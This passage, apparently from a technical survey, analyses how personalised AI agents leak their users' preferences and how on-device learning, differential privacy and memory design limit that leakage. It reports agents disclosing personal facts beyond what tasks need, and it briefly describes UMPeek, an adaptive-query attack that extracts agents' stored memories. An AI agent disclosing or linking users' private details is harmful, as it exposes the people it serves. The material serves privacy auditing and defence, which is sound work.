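Luo and colleagues' results suggest that current agents reveal little in this way. They compared 43 features of the agents' posts and the owners' tweets, including topics, moral language, mood and punctuation. For 37 of them, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher, but the relationships were weak. The median correlation across all 43 features was 0.067, and the strongest, for the use of capital letters, was 0.174. If that feature were normally distributed, an agent's use of capitals would reveal about 0.02 bits about its owner's. The true correlations may be higher, because the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner, and a reader might learn more by combining many features.

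Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to disclose personal facts. An increase of one standard deviation in overall resemblance was associated with a rise of 1.32 percentage points in the chance of a disclosure, which averaged 34.6%. Because the link is so weak, it should be possible to stop most disclosures without making an agent sound less like its owner.

An agent can also write in a neutral style. This hides more about the owner, but an owner who wants reviews written in their personal style loses part of what they asked for. If the agent is only asking a forum how to repair a boiler, a neutral style works just as well, so any trace of the owner's personality is excess leakage.

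## Deciding whether on-device adaptation removes the trade-off

On-device adaptation means learning and using a person's preferences on hardware that the person controls, without sending them elsewhere. It can remove the operator as an observer, but an agent described as "local" may still have others. For example, a research agent that runs on its user's own computer can keep a question from an AI company and still reveal it to the network carrier through the sites it visits.

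### Four questions about what leaves the device

An auditor can check a local agent by asking four questions:

1. Where does it infer the user's preferences? If a server does this, the operator learns them directly.
2. Where do its updates go? An update is anything the agent produces by learning, such as a change to a model, a summary of a conversation or a new entry in its memory.
3. Who can see what it fetches, including web pages, search results and answers from a larger model?
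4. Who can see the action it takes?

On-device adaptation avoids the trade-off only if no outsider's view varies with the user's preference on any of these four points. A view can vary even when the outsider can't read any messages. If a phone contacts a server only when its user has an unusual diet, the contact is a clue to that diet, however well the phone encrypts the message. The auditor also has to consider all the channels together, because two views that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret when someone compares them, as the two lists in private information retrieval do.

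Lin and colleagues point out that keeping conversations on a device does not limit what updates reveal if summaries of those conversations are added to a shared library of skills, or if a server can track changes to the agent's instructions over time.

### Five cases

All five agents in this table infer preferences on the user's phone, so they pass on the first question.

| Agent | Where updates go | Who sees what it fetches | Who sees the action | Result |
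|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders messages already on the phone | nowhere | it fetches nothing | the user | passes |
| Plans meals from a stored catalogue | nowhere | the publisher, who sees the same download for everyone | the user | passes |
| Searches the web | nowhere | the search engine, websites and carriers | the user | fails on fetching |
| Books a restaurant | nowhere | the publisher of a stored restaurant list, who sees the same download for everyone | the restaurant | fails on the action |
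| Sends model updates to a server | the operator | the operator, who sends everyone the same model | the user | fails on updates |

The message agent passes because everything it needs is already on the phone. It would fail if it marked some messages as important and the phone copied those marks to the mail company's server. The meal planner passes only if the times of its downloads don't depend on the user's diet.

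An agent that fails the test sends information off the device, but a better design might prevent that, so the auditor still has to calculate the minimum leakage. For the web-searching agent the minimum is zero in principle, because it could make the same choices from a stored copy of the pages or fetch them by private retrieval. But the restaurant has to see the booking wherever the booking agent runs, so the trade-off remains unless a single booking would suit every user.

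### Downloading everything and choosing locally

The meal planner hides its choice by fetching every option, which is practical because text takes up little space. If a catalogue has 20,000 recipes and each needs 2 kilobytes for its ingredients, method and nutritional values, the whole catalogue is 40 megabytes, about as much as a dozen phone photographs. If 1% of the recipes change each week, the weekly update is 400 kilobytes.

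Pictures would add 2 gigabytes, at 100 kilobytes each. If the agent saved space by downloading pictures only for the recipes it had chosen, the publisher would see which recipes those were, so the agent should download all the pictures or none.

Even information that changes quickly can be small enough for a phone to download in full. In a city with 5,000 restaurants, each with 20 possible booking times and eight possible party sizes, there are 800,000 combinations. A list showing which are free needs one bit for each, or 100 kilobytes. A phone that fetched a new list every five minutes for 12 hours would download about 14 megabytes. It could then find a free table without revealing what sort of restaurant its user wanted, although the chosen restaurant would still receive the booking.

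The method doesn't work for open-ended searches. A billion web pages with 20 kilobytes of text each would fill 20 terabytes, and the web is much larger than that. Some companies also won't share their whole catalogue, because a competitor could copy it.

### Sharing a model but keeping the personal part

A stored catalogue doesn't tell an agent what its user likes, and one person's data may be too little to learn from. *Differentially Private Model Personalization* (Jain, Rush and colleagues, 2021) divides the model into a part that everyone shares and a small part that each person keeps.

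Suppose 50 features describe each film, and a person's taste consists of one weight per feature. Ten ratings aren't enough to estimate 50 weights. But if people's tastes differ mainly in two respects, such as how much they like long films and how much they like violent ones, two numbers describe each person. The shared part is a table that converts the 50 features into scores for those two respects. The method works as follows:

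1. The server publishes a rough version of the table.
2. Each user finds the two personal numbers that best fit their own ratings.
3. The server improves the table using data from many users, with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy.
4. After several rounds, each user calculates their final personal numbers from the finished table and keeps them private.

The table serves as the billboard message, so the method satisfies joint differential privacy by the billboard lemma. Each guarantee covers a person's whole dataset, so it doesn't weaken as they rate more films.

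Jain and colleagues simulated 50,000 users, each with ten data points, 50 features and two numbers specific to that user. At an epsilon of about 5, their method's error was close to its error without privacy protection. The method clearly outperformed both learning from each user's data alone and training one private model for everyone. But the simulated users differed in only two respects, as the method assumes, so the test only shows how well it works when that main assumption is true.

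Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, use a simpler division. Each prediction adds a personal adjustment to shared weights. Only the shared weights need noise, and the personal adjustment can make up for some of the accuracy lost to the noise. Changing how fast the shared part learns relative to the personal part moves the system between purely local learning and a single model for everyone.

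Local learning sacrifices no privacy, but it gains nothing from other people's data. Bietti and colleagues estimate how much data each person needs before local learning is the better choice. With 1,000 users, 100 features, an epsilon of 1 and data as noisy as the theory allows, their formula gives about 1,100 data points per person if we ignore constants. With stricter privacy, at an epsilon of 0.1, it gives about 11. These figures assume that everyone has the same tastes, which is the most favourable case for sharing. When tastes differ, local learning should become the better choice with less data per person.

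Their experiments are consistent with this. One task was to predict the tags on questions from 500 users of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, with 300 to 500 training examples per user. Without noise, a mixture of shared and personal learning was the most accurate. With enough noise for reasonable privacy, a mostly personal mixture worked best. In the other task, recognising handwritten digits, purely local learning did poorly, probably because people write digits in similar ways. In both tasks, choosing the right mixture gave better accuracy at a given level of privacy. More personalisation can therefore mean more privacy, if the extra learning happens on the user's device.

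### What a model update reveals to the server

Joint differential privacy doesn't hide anything from the operator. In Bietti and colleagues' method, each device sends its update to the operator's server without noise, and the server adds the noise afterwards.

For their film example, if a device learns from one rating at a time, the update is

(predicted rating − actual rating) × the film's features

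Say a film's features are 1, 0 and 2, the model predicted four stars and the user gave one. The update is three times the features, or 3, 0 and 6. A server with a list of films can look for one whose features are in the same proportions, and if the multiple is positive, the user liked the film less than the model expected. The method limits the size of the update, but this leaves the proportions unchanged. The ratings never leave the phone, but the operator can work out what the user watched and roughly what they thought of it.

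Using many ratings hides the individual films better but doesn't always hide the person's tastes. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, divide the model as Jain and colleagues do but use a different algorithm, in which each device calculates its own update. They prove a smaller error due to privacy. The personal numbers stay on each device, but every row of the update to the shared table is a multiple of them. If they are 2 and −1, the rows might be 6 and −3, then 12 and −6. The operator can work out the ratio between the personal numbers from any row that isn't all zeros, so the design fails the update question if the operator is the observer. The theorem still holds, because it applies to what the server publishes.

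Secure aggregation can hide each device's update from the server. Each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A single update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the updates together. Jain and colleagues expect real systems to use techniques of this kind. The server would still see the exact total, so an operator that controlled all the other devices could subtract their updates and recover the user's. To prevent this, the devices also need to add a little noise to their updates before sending them.

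Keeping some of the model private also reduces what an attacker can learn, even without a formal guarantee. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel tested this on motion-sensor data in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021). Keeping the personalised layers on the device hid users' attributes, and whether their data was used in training, better than local differential privacy did. It also gave slightly more accurate results than sharing the whole model.

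### Learning without a server

A device that sends no updates avoids the problem entirely, but it has to do all the learning itself. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LOCAL*, built a system that lets an agent serve its user and learn on the same graphics card. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent answers a request and records what happens next, such as a correction from the user or a failed booking.
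2. When the card has time, a model judges from this record whether the answer helped.
3. The system trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leaves the main model unchanged.
4. It puts the new adapter into use and discards saved calculations that depended on the old one.

Replying and learning compete for the same hardware. Liu and colleagues measured how long requests waited before the agent started on them. This table gives the 95th-percentile wait.

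| What else the card was doing | Wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 seconds |
| Judging past answers | 1.4 seconds |
| Judging, and training without interruption | 4.1 seconds |
| Judging, and training that pauses for the user | 2.7 seconds |

Pausing for the user reduced training per hour by 22%. The tests used a standard set of shop-assistant tasks, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the agent got better at them. LOCAL therefore shows that continual learning fits on one consumer card, but not how much users would gain from it.

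Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, did test an adapting agent with people. Their system, HomeLLaMA, turns requests such as "let the party begin" into plans for lights, heating and other devices. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 examples created with GPT-4's help, without using data from the eventual users. The model summarises each conversation as a short profile, stores it locally and consults the three most relevant profiles when a new request arrives. Updating the agent's memory in this way doesn't require retraining the model, so it needs much less computing power than LOCAL's method.

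If the user rejects a plan, HomeLLaMA asks for permission to consult a cloud model. It then rewrites the request and mixes it with invented ones. The system therefore passes the fetching test only when it doesn't consult the cloud model.

Ten people used HomeLLaMA on a laboratory PC over 25 days, for 50 exchanges and about 46 minutes of use on average. Their ratings for personalisation rose, and by the end they hardly ever consulted the cloud. This may be because the system learned more about their tastes. But participants may also have become better at phrasing requests or moved on to easier ones, since they chose their own requests and the study didn't compare the system with a version that didn't learn.

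The study also left out the step in which the agent operates the devices to carry out its plan. Many smart lamps and thermostats receive commands through their maker's servers. Even if an agent infers locally that its user goes to bed at nine, its command to switch off the light could reveal that bedtime to the lamp's maker.

### What running locally costs

HomeLLaMA's plans were less accurate than those of assistants using GPT-4. They scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1, so about three quarters of the devices in them were relevant. Omissions don't lower the score, so a party plan that switched on only one suitable lamp would score 1.

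The models in that study are now old, and local models have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The gap was about seven months for visual reasoning in September and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. But many of the best downloadable models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

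Memory determines which models a device can run. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a good gaming card or laptop. For phones, Artificial Analysis tests only compressed models that fit within 8 gigabytes, including some working memory. At 4 bits per parameter, that rules out anything above about 16 billion parameters. So a phone agent is further behind than a desktop one, though better compression and training keep improving the models that fit. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the score of the best model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 on one index of ability in two years.

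Learning needs more memory than answering. LOCAL's model had 7 billion parameters and took up about 13.5 gigabytes uncompressed, but the whole system used 21.6 to 23.5 of the graphics card's 24 gigabytes. Learning also needs more energy. A card of this kind can draw about 350 watts, so an hour of training uses around a third of a kilowatt-hour. A desktop can supply that, but it is more than 20 times the energy a typical phone battery holds. A phone would have to use a smaller model, train while charging, or store preferences as notes, as HomeLLaMA does.

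A weaker model can also disclose more about its user, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the *Loyal Agents* tests. Moving an agent from the cloud to a phone could therefore protect its user's privacy from the operator but reveal more to sellers. Training can correct this, so an auditor should test the local model that the agent uses.

Learning from one person is slow as well. An agent with no information about its user's diet that tries the eight dishes one at a time will order 3.5 wrong dinners on average before it finds the right one. If it has a statistic showing that 65% of people are vegetarian, it can try the vegetarian dish first, which lowers the average to 1.4. The agent can download this statistic without revealing anything about its user, but other people had to provide the data.

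### Separating these costs from a privacy bound

An engineering limit, unlike a privacy bound, would disappear if the user's device had unlimited memory and computing power. The device could then run the best model instead of a weaker one, provided the model's owner made it available. The web-searching agent could store the whole web, so it wouldn't have to reveal its queries. An auditor should date any figure for these limits, because a gap measured in 2026 may soon close.

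The restaurant would still have to see the dish and would learn 3 bits at perfect service, however powerful the computer running the agent. Only a change in the task would lower this privacy bound, such as adding a dish that suits everyone to the menu.

Slow learning doesn't fit neatly into either category. A faster computer can't create the missing data about people's tastes, but volunteers could provide it in place of this user. If users provide it through a private shared model, the loss of accuracy falls as more people join. In Bietti and colleagues' bound, doubling the number of users halves the loss due to privacy. That loss can be large for a small service, but no one has to reveal their preferences to the operator.

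### Telemetry, backups and people who have the device

Even if an agent keeps everything local, other software on the same phone may send data elsewhere. Telemetry, the automatic reports that programs send to their makers, might include which screens a user opened or the text in memory when a program crashed. If the meal planner has a screen for kidney-friendly recipes, a count of visits to that screen could reveal the diagnosis.

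An auditor can look for this by setting up two identical devices with different preferences, giving them the same tasks and recording everything they send before it is encrypted. Any systematic difference in content, size or timing is a leak. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a revealing message that appears in none of 300 runs could still plausibly occur in up to 1% of runs. Software updates can change what a device sends, so the auditor should repeat the test after each one.

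Backups can undo the privacy benefit of on-device adaptation by copying the agent's memory to a company's servers. If only the user has the encryption key, the company sees just the size and time of each backup. If the company also has a key, it can read the user's preferences, and so can anyone who obtains its records. Personalisation does not require this exposure, since users can keep their backups at home or encrypt them with a key only they hold, and any telemetry the device sends can leave out the agent's activity.

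A shared or seized device is harder to deal with, because local storage gives a detailed record of someone's life to whoever can unlock the phone, which might be a partner, a thief or the police. Encryption helps while the phone is locked. Once it is unlocked, anyone holding it can learn the preferences the agent acts on, for example by asking it to choose dinner and looking at the result. A separate passcode for the agent would keep out people who borrow the phone, but not someone who can force the owner to enter it.

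Deleting records may not help as much as users expect. Lin and colleagues note that removing an original record leaves in place anything the agent derived from it. HomeLLaMA merges similar profiles, so a preference from a deleted conversation could survive in a merged profile. An agent that trains an adapter, as LOCAL's does, stores what it has learned in parameters that no one can edit line by line. The surest way to remove what it learned from a deleted record is to discard the adapter and train a new one without that record, which requires keeping the other records.

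### What the user does with the advice

A local agent can pass all four questions and still increase what outsiders learn, because its user acts on its recommendations. Suppose someone ordering dinner from the eight-dish menu picks the right dish half the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The restaurant learns 0.60 bits from each order. If an agent on the person's phone then recommends the right dish every time and they always follow its advice, the restaurant learns 3 bits from each order, even though the phone sends nothing to anyone.

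This is arguably the user's own disclosure, because the user sees the advice before acting and can ignore it when the wrong person is watching, which isn't possible when an agent orders by itself. But people who find an adviser reliable will often follow its advice without thinking about who can see, and the restaurant then learns the same thing as if the agent had placed the order.

An auditor should therefore ask what the user will probably do with the advice and who will see it. If others can see the user following it, the advice counts as an action under the fourth question. For example, someone whose messages always get a late reply may guess how the message agent ranks them. The meal planner passes if the user cooks with food already at home, but not if they buy the week's ingredients with a loyalty card, which lets the supermarket record what they bought.

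## Accounting for repeated and pooled observation

Most of the checks so far consider one observer and one action at a time. An agent can pass all of them and still expose its user, because one observer may see hundreds of actions and several observers may combine what they have seen. Salha-Galvan and Xu similarly point out that each part of a system may pass its own privacy test while the whole system fails. They want audits to cover a user's full history with a system and to include an attacker who chooses each request based on earlier replies.

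### How repetition defeats a disguise

Suppose a user either eats meat or doesn't, and the restaurant thinks both equally likely. To hide which is true, the agent orders what the user wants only 60% of the time, choosing at random and independently each evening. Any single order is at most 1.5 times as likely from one kind of user as from the other, so epsilon is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. One order gives the restaurant only 0.03 bits of information.

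But the restaurant can keep count and guess that the user prefers whatever the agent has ordered more often:

| Orders seen | Chance the guess is right | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | 2.0 |
| 25 | 85% | 10 |
| 101 | 98% | 41 |
| 365 | over 99.99% | 148 |

After a year, the user has had the wrong dinner about 146 times and has almost no privacy left.

### Adding up privacy budgets

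The last column follows from the basic composition rule that epsilons add. When the agent makes each choice independently, the probability of a sequence is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratios between the two kinds of user multiply and their logarithms add. Twenty-five meat orders in a row are 1.5^25, or about 25,000, times as likely for a meat-eater as for a vegetarian.

A sequence that extreme is rare. The advanced composition theorem in Dwork and Roth's textbook uses this rarity to give a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions, in return for a small delta. For 10,000 actions with an epsilon of 0.01 each, the total is about 6.3 with a delta of one in a million, compared with 100 by simple addition. The theorem helps when each action leaks very little, but for 25 orders at 0.41 each, simple addition gives the better bound.

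An auditor can also work backwards from a total. If the epsilon for a year of nightly dinners must not exceed 1, simple addition allows 0.0027 per dinner, and the agent can be right only 50.07% of the time. The advanced theorem raises this to about 50.2%, which is still barely better than chance.

### Fixing the random choice once

The restaurant can average out the errors only because the agent makes new ones each time it answers. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) addressed this problem for Google's Chrome browser, which needed regular statistics from the same people. In the paper's example, if one person takes the coin-toss survey 100 times and answers yes 75 times, the chance that their true answer is no is about 1 in 10^24.

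With memoisation, the device randomises its answer once, stores the result and reuses it for every report. Even an unlimited number of reports then reveals only the stored answer, so epsilon does not increase after the first. Chrome's system also adds fresh noise to each report, because an unchanging answer could be used to track someone. According to *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023), Windows 10 also used memoisation, but Apple's comparable system did not.

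Memoisation suits statistics, where one person's wrong answer hardly affects a total, but it suits a personalised agent much less well. With a single fixed choice and an epsilon of 1, the agent can be right for 73% of users, far better than 50.07%, but the other 27% get the wrong dinner every night. Those users will presumably complain, and if the agent then switches to a new dish and keeps to it, the restaurant can see which dish it settled on.

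A stored answer also protects less when the truth changes over time. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people every day for their age in days. Each day's true answer is new, so the device has to randomise again, but all the answers point to the same date of birth. An observer can detect even an occasional change if the device switches from one stored answer to another. The Windows design, described in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017), gives many different values the same stored answer, so the answer often stays the same when the value changes.

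Keeping the noise fixed works better for numbers, which can be slightly wrong and still be useful. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that send medical figures to outside services. An agent that adds fresh noise each time leaks more with every service it contacts. It also leaks when it sends both a figure and something calculated from it, such as height and body mass index. The paper's system, RootGuard, adds noise to the original figures once and calculates everything else from the noisy versions.

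In the simulations, an attacker who asked for a figure once had an average error of 21.8%. When each answer had fresh noise, 16 requests reduced the error to 6.2%. With RootGuard, further requests made no difference. For the same total budget, RootGuard also gave more accurate final medical scores, with an average error of 7.8% against 20.3% for fresh noise. The drawback is that if a patient's glucose reading happens to get a large error, every service receives the same error.

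### How varied requests narrow down the answer

Repetition can reveal a preference even when the agent never makes a deliberate mistake. A card issuer that can only tell cheap dishes from expensive ones learns at most 1 bit per order, and repeated orders from the same menu add nothing. But if four of the restaurant's eight dishes are cheap and the restaurant changes which four each month, later orders can add information. The first month's price leaves four possible requirements, the second month's can leave two, and the third month's can leave one. The card issuer can therefore learn all 3 bits even though each payment reveals at most 1 bit.

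UMPeek, the attack that recovers an agent's memories from its choices, exploits the same effect by changing the task. Li and colleagues ran it on 16,323 interactions from four personalisation benchmarks, each with three memory systems. On a balanced subset of 3,072 cases, the text of the agent's first reply gave a recovery score of 0.003 out of 1. The full attack, with about 15 follow-up requests, scored 0.651. A fixed list of about the same number of follow-ups scored 0.281, so more than half of the recovery depended on choosing each request to resolve what earlier replies had left uncertain.

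But a single reply can be enough. Li and colleagues also tested 25 agents built on OpenClaw, after confirming that each remembered one preference. Every agent's first reply contained a choice that matched that preference. The researchers had selected these cases, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in general.

There is only weak evidence so far that keeping a running total of what an agent has revealed is an effective defence. The most effective defence in the study by Li and colleagues keeps such a total and also compares each choice with a stranger's. When they removed the total, the attacker's score barely changed, from 0.179 to 0.190. Removing the comparison raised it to 0.242. Most of the benefit came from withholding individual choices that depended on the user.

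### When two harmless views combine

On a busy evening, eight customers order from the restaurant, one with each dietary requirement. The restaurant packs each meal in a numbered bag and knows what is in it, but not who ordered it. The courier knows that bag five goes to Anna, but not what it contains.

Before the order, Anna was equally likely to have any of the eight requirements. The restaurant's list shows one meal of each kind but not which is hers, and the courier's list has only names and numbers. The restaurant and the courier therefore each learn 0 bits about her requirement, and both would pass separate audits, but if they compare lists, they learn all 3 bits.

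Adding up separate audits therefore doesn't give an upper limit on joint leakage. For two views, O₁ and O₂, the correct sum is

I(T;O₁,O₂) = I(T;O₁) + I(T;O₂|O₁)

The last term is the information the second view adds for someone who already has the first. The courier's list adds 3 bits, although it reveals nothing about the preference on its own, because the bag number appears in both views and links them. If only the preference connected the views, together they could not leak more than the sum of what each leaks alone. The disguised orders meet this condition, and 25 of them together reveal 0.49 bits, less than 25 times what one reveals.

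The rule that epsilons add needs a similar condition, that each new release meets its guarantee given everything the observers have already seen. The two lists in private information retrieval don't meet this condition. Each list has an epsilon of zero by itself, but the pair has no finite epsilon, because the second list is not random to someone who has the first.

### Links that form in the agent's own memory

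An agent can also combine harmless facts itself and state the result. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A third conversation includes a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three conversations reveal that the user is going to counselling there on that date, though no single one does.

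Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. AI validators confirmed that the full history revealed the secret and that no single conversation did. The agent then got an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, so any disclosure was excess leakage. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three replies stated the service, place and date and linked them to the user.

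With Qwen3.5-9B writing the replies, agents using six different memory systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When the model received the complete history instead, it disclosed the secret in 22.9%. Memory systems therefore gave some accidental protection by losing or failing to retrieve information, but they also caused new disclosures. With a system called A-Mem, 15 of the 40 disclosures were in cases where the model had kept the secret when given the full history.

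Yang and colleagues tested five remedies. These are the results for A-Mem:

| Remedy | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed | Replies that refused some or all of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Removing names and codes shared between records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
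| Retrieving one record instead of up to five | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Checking the finished reply with a second model | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

Masking stopped the disclosures but left the agent less capable than one with no history, which completed 12.8% of tasks. Removing the shared names and codes reduced capability much less, and it reduced disclosures even where the sensitive details remained. In 207 cases where the service, place and date were still visible, disclosures with A-Mem fell from 16.4% to 7.7%. An auditor who only searches an agent's memory for sensitive words would miss this difference.

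Checking the finished reply seems to work best, but the second model had been told what each task permitted. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that required the agent to leave out unrelated personal information. The check also covers only one reply at a time, so if the agent gives someone the date in one message and the code in another, that person can still connect the two.

### A single total for everything an observer sees

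The survey by Lin and colleagues, which covers research up to November 2026, shows how to calculate one guarantee for several channels together. It compares two histories of the same user that differ only in whether evening appointments are suitable. The calendar offers two daytime slots and one evening slot. The observer can link the agent's current instructions, its exchanges with an app, and its dealings with the booking service, including timing and errors, but can't see the user's original data.

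The agent learns from experience by rewriting its own instructions, so the restriction affects it in three places. It appears in an example the agent learns from, in another example it uses to test the new instructions, and in its memory. Each use has a privacy cost:

1. **Drafting instructions.** Groups of past examples vote on each next word, and noise hides any one group's vote. Each of K attempts costs ε₀, including retries and failures.
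2. **Choosing a draft.** The agent scores the drafts on its test examples and picks one partly at random, at a cost of ε_v.
3. **Reading memory.** The agent uses a noisy choice between standard summaries, with a cap of B_a on the total cost for this type of fact.

Because the same fact affects all three, the privacy losses add. The whole view has an epsilon of Kε₀ + ε_v + B_a and a delta of Kδ₀. In Lin and colleagues' example, 32 drafting attempts at 0.025 each contribute 0.80, choosing a draft adds 0.30, and two memory reads at 0.25 each add 0.50. The total epsilon is 1.60, with a delta of 0.00000064. If we ignore delta, an observer who began with even odds could become at most 83% sure that the restriction exists.

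The booking adds nothing to the total if the agent bases it only on these protected outputs and public information. In the example, the only slots recommended in the memory summaries are the early and late daytime ones, so the agent never books an evening.

Now suppose the booking program checks the original memory entry instead. It books the evening slot if there is no restriction and a daytime slot if there is. An evening booking is then certain under one history and impossible under the other, so delta would have to be at least 1, which is no protection. The calculation for the instructions and memory reads is still correct, but it doesn't cover the booking itself, which is what the booking service most obviously sees.

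The bound can also fail when the agent behaves as before but the observer sees more. If the agent makes an extra write to cloud storage only when a restriction exists, the storage company's log has the same all-or-nothing difference. Making the same number of writes for everyone would remove that difference, but everything the company sees would still need its own analysis.

Deleting the restriction later doesn't reduce the total leakage, because the booking service still has its receipts. A deletion notice can add to the leakage if only users who had a restriction receive one. If the agent consults the original data again, the new leakage adds to the old.

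These figures come from a calculation, and Lin and colleagues did not build the agent. They rechecked twelve relevant sources and found none that followed one fact through booking, later reuse and deletion as a linked observer would see it. The bound also doesn't show how useful a private booking agent could be if it were allowed to use all three slots.

### Choosing the time span

A per-action epsilon means little without the number of actions, so the auditor has to decide how long to count. The count should cover every action an observer can still look up while the secret matters. For a surprise trip, that may be a dozen bookings over a few weeks. A chronic illness can matter for life, and ten years of weekly orders make 520 observations. Counting by session or billing month is wrong unless the observer deletes its records or can't tell that later orders come from the same user.

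Counting observations matters most for channels where each observation gives partial information, such as noisy choices, coarse price bands and replies to varied requests. If the restaurant can identify the requirement from the first dinner, later dinners add nothing about it, though their dates may reveal when the user is away. Counting is also unnecessary when the agent gives an observer exactly the same view whatever the user prefers, because repeated views then reveal nothing about the preference, provided their number and timing don't depend on it either.

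### Choosing which observers may cooperate

A privacy test that assumes observers never share information would pass the restaurant and the courier, but one that assumes they all do would fail almost any useful agent, since some observer usually sees the action and another knows the user's name. Anshumaan and colleagues lean towards the stricter assumption. They treat any value sent to any service as potentially exposed, because an honest company can suffer a breach or receive a court order.

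A workable rule is to group observers that can match their records and could realistically share them. Records can be matched by order number, card number, email address or precise time. They can be shared through common ownership, a data-sharing contract, a shared supplier or the sale of a company's records. A restaurant and a courier that work through the same delivery platform clearly belong together, because the platform already holds both sets of records, but a passer-by and the card issuer probably don't.

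The auditor can then treat each group as one observer whose channel is everything its members see, and repeat the test for minimum leakage. Starting with the largest plausible group makes sense because, by the data-processing inequality, no smaller group within it can learn more. If the largest group passes, every group within it passes too. If it fails, the auditor can remove one member or one shared identifier at a time to find what the leak depends on. For Anna's dinner, the leak depends on the number on the bag. If the platform gave the restaurant and the courier unrelated numbers and all eight bags left together, the two of them could no longer tell which meal was hers, although the platform still could.
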